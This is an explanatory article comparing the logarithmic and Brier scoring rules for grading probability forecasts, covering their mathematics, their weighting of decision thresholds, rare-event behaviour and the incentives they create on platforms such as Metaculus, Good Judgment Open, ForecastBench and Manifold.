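# Log score versus Brier score: choosing how to grade forecasters

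## How the two scores work

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a forecast by turning the stated probability and the outcome into a number. Two rules are standard for yes-or-no questions. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic (log) score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. The rules grade probabilities close to 0% and 100% differently, so the choice between them matters for forecasts of rare events, such as the unlikely catastrophes that some people fear from AI.

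Suppose one forecaster gave an event a 1% chance, another gave it 0.1%, and the event happened. Their Brier scores are 0.99² = 0.980 and 0.999² = 0.998. Lower is better, so the second forecaster did worse, but by less than 2%. Their log scores are ln 0.01 = −4.61 and ln 0.001 = −6.91, so by this measure the second did 50% worse. The gap of 2.30 is the natural logarithm of 10. Two forecasters' log scores differ by this amount whenever one gave the actual outcome ten times the probability that the other did, whether they said 50% and 5% or 0.01% and 0.001%.

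### Definitions and scales

For a stated probability f, the Brier score is (1 − f)² if the event happens and f² if it does not. The log score is ln f if the event happens and ln(1 − f) if it does not, so the best possible log score is 0. Higher log scores are better, so it helps to reverse the sign to get the log penalty, for which lower is better, as with the Brier score.

The table gives both scores for a forecaster who put the stated probability on one side of a question. A hit means that side came true, and a miss means it didn't.

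| Stated probability | Brier, hit | Brier, miss | Log penalty, hit | Log penalty, miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.010 | 4.605 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.9980 | 0.001 | 6.908 |

If a forecaster's confidence in a wrong outcome rises from 99% to 99.9%, the Brier penalty barely changes because it is already close to its maximum of 1. The log penalty, which has no maximum, rises by 2.30.

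Published Brier scores come on two scales: the original, which runs from 0 to 2, and the one used in the table, which runs from 0 to 1. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared gaps over every category of outcome, so a rain forecast had one squared gap for "rain" and an equal one for "no rain". Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5 on the original scale and 0.25 on the table's. The doubling doesn't change how forecasters rank, but it can mislead a reader who compares a 0.2 from one source with a 0.2 from another.

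Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, was worried about hedging. Forecasters under an arbitrary points system may find it easier to study the points than the weather, and then forecast something other than what they expect. He offered his score as a scheme that gives them no reason to do this. In his worked example, ten actual rain forecasts score 0.19 on the 0-to-2 scale. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42, even though it rained on three of the ten occasions. The log score is almost as old. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces it back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

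The rules also differ on questions with three or more possible outcomes. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives the example of a football match in which Brazil beats Ghana. One forecaster had given 50% to a Brazil win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss; another had given 55%, 45% and 0%. The second forecaster has the better log score because they gave the actual result a higher probability. The first has the better Brier score because it also depends on how a forecaster spread the remaining probability over the results that did not occur. This disagreement cannot arise when there are only two outcomes.

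### Honest reports and the cost of error

A scoring rule is strictly proper if you can get the best expected score only by reporting your true belief. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives an example of a plausible rule that fails this test, in which a weather forecaster is paid an amount equal to the probability she gave to what happened. Suppose she believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. If she reports those probabilities, her expected payment is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she falsely claims to be certain of sun, it rises to 0.70.

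Grading by the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome has the same defect. The best report is then 100% for anything with a probability above 50% and 0% for anything below 50%, as the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) point out. Squaring the gap fixes this. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) found in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* that 2 is the only exponent that gives a proper rule.

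To prove that the Brier score is strictly proper, let p be what the forecaster believes and f what she reports. Her expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

Multiplying out both sides confirms the equality. The last term does not contain f, so her report cannot change it. The squared term is zero when f = p and positive otherwise, so only an honest report gives her the best expected score.

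For the log rule, her expected penalty is

−p ln f − (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

The slope of this expression with respect to f is (f − p)/(f(1 − f)), which is negative when f is below p and positive when f is above it. The expected penalty therefore again has its only minimum at f = p.

The same algebra gives the price of a wrong forecast. Even someone who knows the true probability p pays something on average, since the outcome is still uncertain: p(1 − p) under Brier, and −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) under the log penalty. The expected loss of a report is how much worse it scores on average than the true probability would. Subtracting the unavoidable part leaves

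Brier: (f − p)²

Log: p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

The log expression is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one probability distribution lies from another. MacKay connects it to gambling. Suppose a bookmaker offers even odds on a coin that you know lands heads 60% of the time. If you stake the fraction of your money that makes it grow fastest in the long run, the logarithm of your money rises by about 0.020 per toss on average. This increase equals the bookmaker's expected loss, under the log rule, for treating the coin as fair.

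The log score penalizes an error near zero much more than an error of the same size near 50%, while the Brier score penalizes both equally. Suppose one forecaster reports 0.1% when the true probability is 1%, and another reports 49.1% when it is 50%. Both are 0.9 percentage points too low, which adds 0.009² = 0.000081 to each forecaster's expected Brier loss. Under the log score, the first error adds about 0.0141 and the second about 0.00016, so the penalty near zero is roughly 87 times as large. The log penalty also depends on the direction of the error. Reporting 1% when the true probability is 0.1% adds about 0.0067, less than half the penalty for the opposite mistake, while the Brier penalty is the same in both directions.

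### Whose decisions count

Both treatments are mathematically valid, and each fits a different population of people who might use the forecast.

In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) describes Alice deciding whether to take an umbrella. If she takes it, she loses 1 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. If she leaves it at home, she loses 4 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. If the probability of rain is x, her expected loss is 2 − x with the umbrella and 4x without it, so she should take it when x is above 2/5. That figure is her decision threshold, the probability above which a person using the forecast would act. Compared with the right choice, she loses 3 more if she leaves the umbrella and it rains, and 2 more if she takes it and it stays dry. Rescaled to add up to 1, these extra losses are 3/5 and 2/5.

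Leaving aside the size of the stakes, anyone with a threshold of t loses t by acting when nothing happens, and 1 − t by failing to act when the event happens. For someone with a threshold of 1%, a missed disaster is therefore 99 times as bad as a needless precaution.

Now let many people with different thresholds rely on the same forecast f. Let w(t) be the weight of threshold t, meaning how common it is multiplied by how much is at stake for the people who have it. If the event happens, everyone with a threshold above f has failed to act, and their combined loss is

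∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, for t from f to 1.

If the event does not happen, everyone with a threshold below f has acted for nothing, and their combined loss is

∫ t w(t) dt, for t from 0 to f.

Together these two losses make up a scoring rule that is proper whatever the weights. Reporting f when the true probability is p misleads only people whose threshold t lies between f and p. Each of them loses, on average, the distance between t and p (times the stakes), and nobody gains. If every interval of thresholds carries some weight, any false report raises the expected loss, so the rule is strictly proper.

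Conversely, M. J. Schervish showed in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that essentially every proper rule for yes-or-no forecasts has this form. Each proper rule therefore has its own set of weights, which determine whose losses it averages. Buja and colleagues credit earlier versions of the result to work from 1966 and 1971.

For the Brier score the weight is the same at every threshold. Put w(t) = 2 into the two formulas:

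event: ∫ 2(1 − t) dt, for t from f to 1, = (1 − f)²

no event: ∫ 2t dt, for t from 0 to f, = f².

For the log penalty the weight is w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)). One factor cancels in each formula:

event: ∫ (1/t) dt, for t from f to 1, = −ln f

no event: ∫ 1/(1 − t) dt, for t from 0 to f, = −ln(1 − f).

(Some sources, Buja and colleagues included, write the Brier weight as 1. That produces half the Brier score and the same rankings. The software documentation in scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* has the 2.)

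Levinstein expresses the Brier weights as a bet. A ticket pays $2 if the event happens, and its price is a random amount between $0 and $2, with every price equally likely. Someone relying on the forecast buys the ticket whenever its price is below the expected payout. The Brier score is exactly how many dollars worse they do, on average, than someone who knew the outcome.

The log score's weight is 4 at a threshold of 50%, about 101 at 1% and about 1,001 at 0.1%, while the Brier score's weight is 2 at every threshold. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) describes the log score's weighting as an even average over the log-odds of the threshold, ln(t/(1 − t)). Under the log score, thresholds between 0.1% and 1% therefore count about as much in total as those between 24% and 76%. Under the Brier score, the range from 24% to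 76% counts about 58 times as much as the range from 0.1% to 1%.

The forecaster who said 0.1% instead of 1% misled only people with thresholds between those two numbers, and the one who said 49.1% instead of 50% misled only those in an equally narrow band near the middle. The Brier score gives the two groups equal weight, but the log score gives the first group far more, which is why the penalties differed by a factor of 87.

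### Choosing the weights

Choosing a rule therefore means judging which decisions matter, and neither the log score nor the Brier score will fit most users exactly. Levinstein gives the example of the chance that his house burns down next year. Whether it is 1% or 0.01% makes a large difference to how much insurance he should buy, so the log score seems to suit his needs in that range. But he would act the same whether the chance was one in a million or one in ten million, and the log scores for those two forecasts would still differ by 2.30 if the house burned down.

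Medical statisticians have raised a similar complaint against the Brier score. A doctor deciding on a biopsy may only act at thresholds between, say, 5% and 20%, but the Brier score averages evenly over all thresholds, so it mostly reflects decisions that no clinician faces. Flores and colleagues accept the point and propose versions of both scores that average over a limited range. This seems right when the relevant range is known. The case for a broad average is stronger for public forecasts, which have many unknown users.

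Buja and colleagues offer a more flexible way to set the weights, the beta family of rules:

w(t) = t^(α − 1) × (1 − t)^(β − 1).

Setting α = β = 0 gives the log weighting, and α = β = 1 gives the flat Brier weighting. Setting both to ½ gives a compromise between the two. Larger equal values concentrate the weight around 50%, and in the limit the score depends only on whether the forecast was on the right side of 50%. Unequal values shift where the weight is concentrated. For example, α = 30 and β = 90 concentrate it around 25%.

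That precision has a drawback, as Merkle and Steyvers point out in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*. Under the rule centred on 25%, a forecaster who always says 85% gets nearly the same score as one who always says 50%. The rule is still formally strictly proper, but over much of the range it gives forecasters almost no reason to be careful.

Earlier researchers often found that the popular scoring rules rank forecasters in much the same order. Merkle and Steyvers got a different result with ten volunteers who answered the same 21 questions about world events. The rank correlation between the Brier and log orderings was 0.15, where 1 would mean identical orders. One volunteer came third under the Brier rule and last under the log rule, because some of that person's extreme forecasts were wrong. The result shows that a forecaster's rank can depend heavily on the rule, but 0.15 is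 a poor guide to how much the two rules usually differ, because the sample was small and several of the Brier scores were nearly tied.

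## Confident misses and rare events

The log and Brier scores can rank two forecasters differently even when neither made a wild claim. Suppose two people answer the same 200 questions about unlikely events. One says 1% every time, the other says 0.1% every time, and exactly one of the events happens. The table shows their total scores. Higher log scores and lower Brier scores are better.

| | Always 1% | Always 0.1% |
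|---|---|---|
| Log score, the one event | −4.61 | −6.91 |
| Log score, the 199 non-events | −2.00 | −0.20 |
| **Log score, total** | **−6.61** | **−7.11** |
| Brier score, the one event | 0.9801 | 0.9980 |
| Brier score, the 199 non-events | 0.0199 | 0.0002 |
| **Brier score, total** | **1.0000** | **0.9982** |

The 1% forecaster has the better log score, and the 0.1% forecaster has a slightly better Brier score.

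Under the Brier score, forecasting 1% instead of 0.1% lowers the penalty by 0.0179 when an event happens and raises it by 0.000099 when it doesn't, so the 1% forecast scores better overall only if more than about 0.55% of the events happen. Under the log score, the penalty falls by 2.30 or rises by 0.00905, which puts the cut-off at about 0.39%. The actual frequency was one in 200, or 0.5%, so the Brier score favors the 0.1% forecast and the log score favors the 1% forecast.

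The cut-offs differ because the Brier score measures error by difference, while the log score measures it by ratio when probabilities are small. The observed 0.5% is 0.4 percentage points from 0.1% and 0.5 points from 1%, so the 0.1% forecaster was closer by difference. But 0.5% is a factor of five from 0.1% and only a factor of two from 1%, so the 1% forecaster was closer by ratio.

With 200 questions, the rules disagree only if exactly one event happens. In that case, the log score favors the 1% forecaster and the Brier score favors the 0.1% forecaster. If no events happen, both rules favor the 0.1% forecaster, and if two or more happen, both favor the 1% forecaster. The Brier score is therefore more likely to favor forecasts that are too low, and the log score forecasts that are too high. If the events are independent and each has a 1% chance, the Brier score puts the wrong forecaster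 ahead about 40% of the time, compared with about 13% for the log score. If each has a 0.1% chance, the log score puts the wrong forecaster ahead about 18% of the time, compared with about 2% for the Brier score.

### The case for the log score

The main statistical argument for the log score is that it measures how probable a forecaster made the outcomes that occurred. The product of the probabilities a forecaster gave to all 200 outcomes is the probability of the whole record according to that forecaster, which statisticians call the likelihood. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is the total log score. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that the better forecast is the one with the higher likelihood.

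In the example, the record was 1.65 times as probable under the 1% forecaster's probabilities as under the other's. If you assumed that one of the two had the right probabilities and gave each an equal chance, you should now favour the 1% forecaster by 1.65 to 1, so the record is weak evidence. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, notes that the log score is the only rule consistent with this way of updating your trust in experts.

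This argument is most convincing if one of the forecasters is right. Often they are all wrong and you want to know whose errors would do you less harm, but you can't determine that from the likelihood. If the true chance is 0.5%, someone who should act above 0.3% is better off with the 1% forecaster, while someone who should act only above 0.7% is better off with the 0.1% forecaster.

Another argument comes from Kelly betting, which means betting to make your money grow fastest in the long run. For a coin with a 60% chance of heads, at even odds, MacKay's formula gives a stake of 20% of your money on heads. Heads then multiplies your money by 1.2 (0.6/0.5), and tails multiplies it by 0.8 (0.4/0.5). In general, each result multiplies a Kelly bettor's money by the probability she gave it divided by the bookmaker's probability, so the logarithm of her money rises by the gap between her log score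 and the bookmaker's. If the two forecasters in the example had bet this way against the same bookmaker, the 1% forecaster would have finished with 1.65 times as much money as the other, whatever the bookmaker's probabilities were.

A Kelly bettor who gives an event zero probability stakes everything against it and goes bankrupt if it happens. MacKay points out that the log score's infinite penalty is accurate in this case.

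But few people stake everything they have on their forecasts. Even gamblers often bet only a fixed fraction of the Kelly stake, because the full amount is risky for anyone who overestimates their edge. When someone makes many separate decisions with modest, fixed stakes, their losses add up instead of multiplying, and one bad miss doesn't ruin them. The log score may still suit them, but the Kelly argument doesn't show that it does.

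Jewson objects to the Brier score with an example in which an event has a 10% chance and the two forecasts are 0% and 25%. Their expected Brier losses exceed that of a correct forecast by 0.10² = 0.01 and 0.15² = 0.0225, so the 0% forecast does better. Jewson thinks this is plainly the wrong answer. The 0% forecast rules out something that happens one time in ten, while the 25% forecast is merely too high. The 0% forecast also does better if the true chance is 1 in 1,000 and the other forecast is 1 in 400. *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) gives the general result that if the true probability is below 50%, a forecast of 0% has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability.

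Under the log score, the 0% forecast has an infinite expected loss, so the 25% forecast scores better. A 2% forecast would also score worse than the 25% forecast, with an expected loss of 0.084 against 0.072, but a 3% forecast would score better.

This conclusion seems to depend on what users want, although Jewson says it doesn't require a detailed analysis of that. The 0% forecast misleads people whose decision thresholds lie between 0% and 10%, and the 25% forecast misleads people whose thresholds lie between 10% and 25%. If people are spread evenly over that range and have equal stakes, the 25% forecast does more damage in total, and the Brier score ranks the two forecasts correctly. The 0% forecast looks much worse for a flood or a fire, because precautions are then worth taking at low probabilities. So the example is a good argument for the log score when most of the important thresholds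 are low.

### The case for the Brier score

Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, wanted to compare how well competing theories predict experimental results. He proved that, apart from rescaling, the Brier score is the only rule with four properties, which *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) summarizes. The rule must be strictly proper. Reordering the possible outcomes must not change the scores, and neither must adding an outcome that cannot occur. Reporting q when the true probabilities are p must worsen the average score by as much as reporting p when the true probabilities are q.

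The log score fails only the last of these tests. Suppose one theory gives an event a 0% chance and another gives it 10%. Under the Brier score, whichever theory is wrong has an expected loss of 0.01. Under the log score, the 0% theory has an infinite expected loss if the 10% theory is true, but the 10% theory has an expected loss of only 0.105 if the 0% theory is true. Selten's symmetry appeals to a referee who doesn't know which theory is right and wants to treat both alike.

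However, a single event refutes the 0% theory, while no number of non-events can strictly refute the 10% theory. Under the 10% theory, the probability of an unbroken run of non-events doesn't fall below 1% until the run reaches 44. The log score's asymmetry reflects this difference. The symmetry requirement also assumes that overestimates and underestimates do equal harm, which is often false for rare disasters.

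Selten's other objection, as Merkle and Steyvers report it, is that a forecaster's average log score can never recover once an event they called impossible happens. Suppose a forecaster answers 1,000 questions, giving 99% to what happens on 999 of them and 0% to what happens on the last. Her total Brier score is 1.10, compared with 250 for someone who said 50% every time. Her total log score is minus infinity, compared with −693 for the other person, so the log score ranks her as the worse forecaster, which is absurd.

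Defenders of the log score reply that nobody should say 0%. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, cites Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not occurred in n trials a probability of 1/(n + 2) on the next trial, which is never zero. MacKay mentions "Cromwell's rule", named after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Scottish army to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Avoiding 0% is good advice for forecasters, but it doesn't show that one lapse should cancel 999 good answers. A reported 0% may be a rounded 0.3% or a typing error, and a theory of human behaviour may be very useful even if distracted subjects occasionally do what it rules out.

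A more practical answer is clipping, or limiting the probabilities that forecasters may enter, as the forecasting site Metaculus does. With limits of 0.1% and 99.9%, the forecaster's one lapse would score −6.91, and her total would be about −17 instead of −693. The drawback is that someone who believes an event has a 0.01% chance can no longer enter that probability. Clipping solves Selten's problem with zeros, but it doesn't resolve the rest of the disagreement, because both forecasters in the 200-question example were already within these limits.

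### Errors in each direction

Machete compares pairs of forecasts that are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. If the true probability is 10%, forecasts of 5% and 15% have the same expected Brier score. Under the log score, the expected loss is 0.021 for the 5% forecast and 0.011 for the 15% forecast. Machete proves that the log score always favours the less confident forecast in such a pair. The spherical score, a third well-known proper rule, favours the more confident one.

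The log score is strictly proper, so it doesn't reward hedging. If two forecasts are both too cautious, the bolder one gets the better log score. The choice of score matters when comparing imperfect forecasters. For drought in the UK, Machete recommends the log score, because an underestimate could leave water companies too relaxed about usage and lead to shortages. For extreme inflation, Machete recommends the spherical score, because an exaggerated probability could set off panic buying.

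If the two outcomes have very different consequences, a better option may be a rule that treats them differently from the start. The log and Brier scores both give the same result if you turn a question around and ask whether the event will *not* happen. MacKay suggests an asymmetric rule for paying an earthquake forecaster, in which a forecast of q earns

1 − q if there is no earthquake

1 − q + ln q if there is one.

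If the true probability is p, a forecast of q has an expected payment of 1 − q + p ln q. This is highest when q = p, so the rule is strictly proper. Suppose the right forecast for an earthquake is usually below one in a million. A forecaster who reports it gives up almost nothing on a normal day but loses at least 13.8 if an earthquake strikes. If she raises her forecast to one in ten, she gives up a tenth of her normal payment but loses only about 2.3 in an earthquake.

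This rule gives a decision threshold t a weight of 1/t. Near 0%, this nearly equals the log score's weight. Near 100%, it falls to 1, while the log score's weight grows without limit. The rule therefore penalizes a forecaster heavily for dismissing an earthquake that happens, but only mildly for being sure of one that doesn't.

### Evidence from real forecasts

The two rules can rank forecasters very similarly. Bickel studied five years of Stanford University exams in which 1,030 students gave probabilities for the four possible answers to each question. The rank correlation between the students' total scores under the two rules was 0.991. In an older experiment that Bickel cites, 72 people forecast stock prices and the correlation was 0.864, although some individuals' ranks changed a great deal. The Stanford figure may overstate the usual agreement, because the exams used the log score,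 which gave students a strong reason to avoid confident mistakes.

The correlation of 0.15 that Merkle and Steyvers found in their small sample is therefore unusual, but their data do show how much confident misses can hurt a log score. The volunteer who came third under the Brier score and last under the log score had an average Brier score of 0.16, well ahead of the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But that person's average log penalty was 1.08, much worse than the 0.69 for always saying 50%. Seven of the ten volunteers did worse than always saying 50% under the log score, compared with two under the Brier score.

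Merkle and Steyvers also compared 624 forecasters with the crowd, meaning the average of everyone's forecasts. The crowd beat 519 of them (83%) under the Brier score and a similar share under the log score, but only 333 (53%) under an asymmetric proper rule that puts most weight on low probabilities. The researchers had coded every "event" as a change from the status quo, such as a new conflict or a change of leader. The crowd was good at predicting that nothing would change, but it gave low probabilities to some of the changes that did occur, and the asymmetric rule penalized those forecasts heavily. Merkle and Steyvers don't recommend that rule, which gives nearly equal scores to all forecasts above about 70%. Still, the result suggests that how a rule treats the two outcomes can matter more than whether it is logarithmic or quadratic.

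When events are rare, there may also be too little data for any scoring rule to work well. Serafini and colleagues simulated 10,000 small regions, each with a 0.1% chance of an earthquake. They compared a model that gave the correct probability with one that gave a third of it, and declared a winner only when a confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero. The log score identified the correct model 30% of the time and the Brier score 21%. Nearly all the other comparisons were inconclusive. When the lower probability was the correct one, each rule identified the correct model 15% of the time.

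So the log score was better at exposing a model whose forecasts were too low, as in the 200-question example, but the advantage was small. Favoring the higher model took 12 earthquakes under the log score and 13 under the Brier score. More importantly, even 10,000 forecasts were usually too few to detect a threefold error. Serafini and colleagues conclude that the choice of rule should depend on the use. They suggest that the log score may be right for a public alarm system, where overconfidence could lead to deaths, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous.

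A scoring rule also can't detect errors that the questions don't cover. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had language models forecast a simulated strategy game. They used the Brier score to grade yes-or-no questions, such as whether a civilization's treasury would exceed its earlier level. For questions that required a range of possible values, they used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for every possible cut-off.

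More capable models were more accurate on the yes-or-no questions (a rank correlation of 0.45 between capability and accuracy) but less accurate on the range questions at the longest horizon (−0.42). The question format did not cause this difference, which also appeared when the researchers calculated both kinds of score from the same range forecasts. For the four quantities most prone to sharp declines, more capable models did better on the Brier score at one ordinary cut-off (0.50) and worse on CRPS (−0.50). The stronger models had raised their upper estimates in response to rapid growth, so their forecasts were far too high when growth collapsed. Forecasts of historical measles outbreaks showed a similar pattern, with stronger models getting worse CRPS results at long horizons but not worse Brier scores at a single cut-off. The most capable model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, has since been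 superseded.

This is weaker evidence against the Brier score than it first appears. CRPS is itself made of Brier scores, so the problem was hidden by asking about only one cut-off, not by squaring the errors. Merrill and colleagues recommend CRPS, the log score, or Brier scores at several high cut-offs. On yes-or-no questions about extreme values, switching to the log score might not help much, because these models gave such values too much probability, and the log score penalises that mistake less than the opposite one.

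## What forecasting platforms use, and the incentives that follow

Metaculus bases its scores on the log score, while Good Judgment Open and the AI benchmark ForecastBench use versions of the Brier score. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, mainly rewards trading profit. Most platforms also average scores over time, compare forecasters with each other or award prizes, and any of these can undo the incentive to report honestly.

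### Metaculus and the log score

Metaculus chose the log score because it is more sensitive when probabilities are below 10% or above 90%, and forecasting consequential events in those ranges is one of the site's main goals. This fits the weights described earlier, in which the log score gives far more weight than the Brier score to people who would act at low probabilities.

The site reports two main scores, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes. The baseline score compares a forecast with a 50% guess. On a yes-or-no question it equals

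100 × (1 + log₂ f),

where f is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. An 80% forecast earns 68 points if it is right and loses 132 if it is wrong.

The peer score is a forecaster's log score minus the average log score of everyone else on the question, multiplied by 100. Suppose everyone else says 5% and you say 10%. You gain 100 × ln(0.10/0.05) = 69.3 points if the event happens and lose 100 × ln(0.95/0.90) = 5.4 if it doesn't. A hard question lowers everyone's log score, so peer scores are a fairer way to compare people who answered different questions.

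Metaculus clips forecasts at 0.1% and 99.9%, which limits the worst baseline score to −897 and the worst peer score to −691. Clipping also makes 0.1% the best available report for anyone who believes the probability is lower, because the expected penalty rises as a report moves away from the forecaster's belief. Someone who believes 0.01% loses only about 0.07 peer points on average by entering 0.1%, but her public forecast is then ten times too high, and readers can't distinguish it from a sincere forecast of 0.1%. Clipping therefore discards information about the very unlikely events for which the log score is most useful.

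### Relative Brier scores and the choice of questions

Good Judgment Open is a public site from which the company Good Judgment recruits "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes the site's scoring as a Brier score averaged over time, along with a relative version that subtracts the crowd's score. The RAND Forecasting Initiative ran on software from the same supplier. It has closed, but its archive still ranks forecasters by relative Brier score.

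An average Brier score gives forecasters a reason to avoid hard questions. A forecaster with an average of 0.16 should expect any question with a true probability between 20% and 80% to worsen it, even if she knows that probability exactly. An honest report at 20% has an expected score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the expected score rises as the probability approaches 50%. If she reports anything between 40% and 60%, her average gets worse whichever way the question resolves.

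Subtracting the crowd's score reduces this problem but creates another. If the crowd says 5% and you know the event won't happen, reporting 0% beats the crowd by only 0.0025, or 0.005 on the doubled scale. Sempere and Lawsen say good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average, so answering would make their average worse. On Metaculus, lowering a 5% forecast to 0.1% earns about 5 peer points if the event doesn't happen, while the median peer score on such questions was 2 in November 2023. The log score therefore gives people more reason to correct a crowd forecast that is slightly too high for an unlikely event.

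Adding scores up instead of averaging them removes the reason to skip questions, but it rewards people for copying the crowd forecast on as many questions as possible. A top-50 Metaculus forecaster estimated that copying the crowd could put a new user in the site's top 100 within a few months. Metaculus now hides the crowd forecast at the start of many tournament questions.

Metaculus has also had trouble ranking forecasters by average peer score. When it tested such a ranking, the winners were people who had got lucky on fewer than five questions. With a minimum of 30 questions, the winners had answered only slightly more than 30. If a forecaster has answered fewer than 40 questions, the site now counts each question short of 40 as a score of zero.

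### ForecastBench and the Brier Index

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its main measure is the Brier Index:

(1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

Always forecasting 50% gives an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* because few people find squared probabilities intuitive. They first claimed that the index was strictly proper, but withdrew the claim in March 2026 after two readers pointed out the mistake.

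On a single question, the square root cancels the square and leaves the unsquared gap, which is the improper rule described earlier. The best report for a 70% belief is therefore 100%. With two independent questions at 70%, the best report on each is still 100%, and with three it is about 87%. Kučinskas and colleagues find that with ten such questions, the best report is very close to 70%.

When events are rare, it takes many more questions for honest reporting to become the best strategy. Suppose there are 100 independent questions, each with a 1% chance. Reporting 0% on all of them gives an expected index of 92.3%, compared with 91.9% for honest reports. A forecaster who reports 0% has a 37% chance of a perfect score, because that is the chance that none of the events happens, and the square root makes a small reduction in error most valuable when the error is near zero. Reporting 0% remains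 the best strategy until there are more than 200 questions.

This is a good reason not to use the index as a reward on a set of unlikely events, but it is a much smaller problem for ForecastBench. The benchmark scores each system on hundreds of questions with a wide range of probabilities. It also takes the square root only after averaging, so the index ranks systems in the same order as their average Brier scores.

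The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced in July 2026 that a system from Cassi AI had overtaken the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction sites, although the difference could easily be due to chance. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that by 11 August Cassi's index on these questions was 76.6, against 75.6 for the superforecasters. Metaculus also compares AI systems with professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could also easily be due to chance.

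ForecastBench's index is hard to compare across dates. For questions with a market price, the benchmark adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. It then adds back the market's average Brier score over the whole pool and takes the square root. The superforecasters made all their forecasts in July 2024, but their index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August as harder questions joined the pool. They and the AI systems also saw a market price for each question, and Dominus calculates that submitting that price every time would have scored 70.9.

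### Paying forecasters through a market

A prediction market doesn't have to score each trader. Manifold describes trading profit as the main way to earn mana, its play money. It also publishes figures on how accurate its prices have been, but these don't determine what traders earn.

Profit can still amount to a scoring rule. The economist Robin Hanson designed an automated market maker that always offers to trade and raises its price as people buy. Someone who moves the price from p to f, and holds the shares until the question resolves, makes a profit of

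b × (ln f − ln p) if the event happens

b × (ln(1 − f) − ln(1 − p)) if it does not,

where b sets the size of the market. Each trader therefore earns the difference between her log score and that of the previous price. With b = 100, moving the price from 5% to 10% means paying 5.4 for 74.7 shares that are worth 1 each if the event happens. She makes 69.3 or loses 5.4, exactly as in the peer score example. Her expected profit is highest if she moves the price to the probability she believes. Most of the payments cancel out from one trader to the next, so a market maker that starts at 50% can lose at most 69.3 in total, however many people trade.

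Manifold's market maker is similar but doesn't use the log score. In a market that opens at 50%, it holds a pool of "yes" shares and a pool of "no" shares, and keeps the product of the two quantities constant. Working through the trades gives a profit, if the event happens, of

k × (√((1 − p)/p) − √((1 − f)/f)),

where k depends on the size of the pools. If the event doesn't happen, the same formula applies with each probability replaced by its complement. This is also a strictly proper rule, and it belongs to the beta family described earlier, with α = β = −½. It puts even more weight on extreme probabilities than the log score does. Under Hanson's rule, a trader who doubles the price of an event that then happens earns the same whether she started from 0.5% or 5%. Under Manifold's, she earns about three times as much from 0.5%.

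These formulas apply only to people who trade with the market maker and hold their shares to the end. People can also trade with each other or sell early, so someone may profit by predicting the next price instead of the outcome. *Forecasting rules and their flaws* notes that paying people by profit also discourages them from forecasting long-term questions. If an event is priced at 5% and you are certain it won't happen, you can pay about 95 for shares that will be worth 100. That is a good return over a month, but only about 0.5% a year over ten years. Prices for unlikely, distant events can therefore stay too high even when traders know the events are less likely than the prices imply.

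### Forecasts that change over time

Most platforms let forecasters update their forecasts while a question is open, so they need a way to combine several forecasts into one score. Metaculus averages the score over the whole time the question is open, counting the time before someone's first forecast as zero. Suppose a question is open for five days and the event happens. A forecaster who skips the first day, then says 40% for one day, 70% for two days and 80% for the last day has daily baseline scores of 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, which average 27.

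A Brier score of zero is perfect, so a platform can't score missing days as zero. Many studies of superforecasters instead averaged each person's Brier scores from their first forecast onward. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, point out that this rewards people for waiting until the answer becomes clearer. Filling in the missing days with the crowd's average helps, but the crowd usually improves too, so people can still gain by waiting. Schuler and colleagues recommend a strictly proper version of the Brier score that counts later errors more heavily, since mistakes are less excusable once more information is available.

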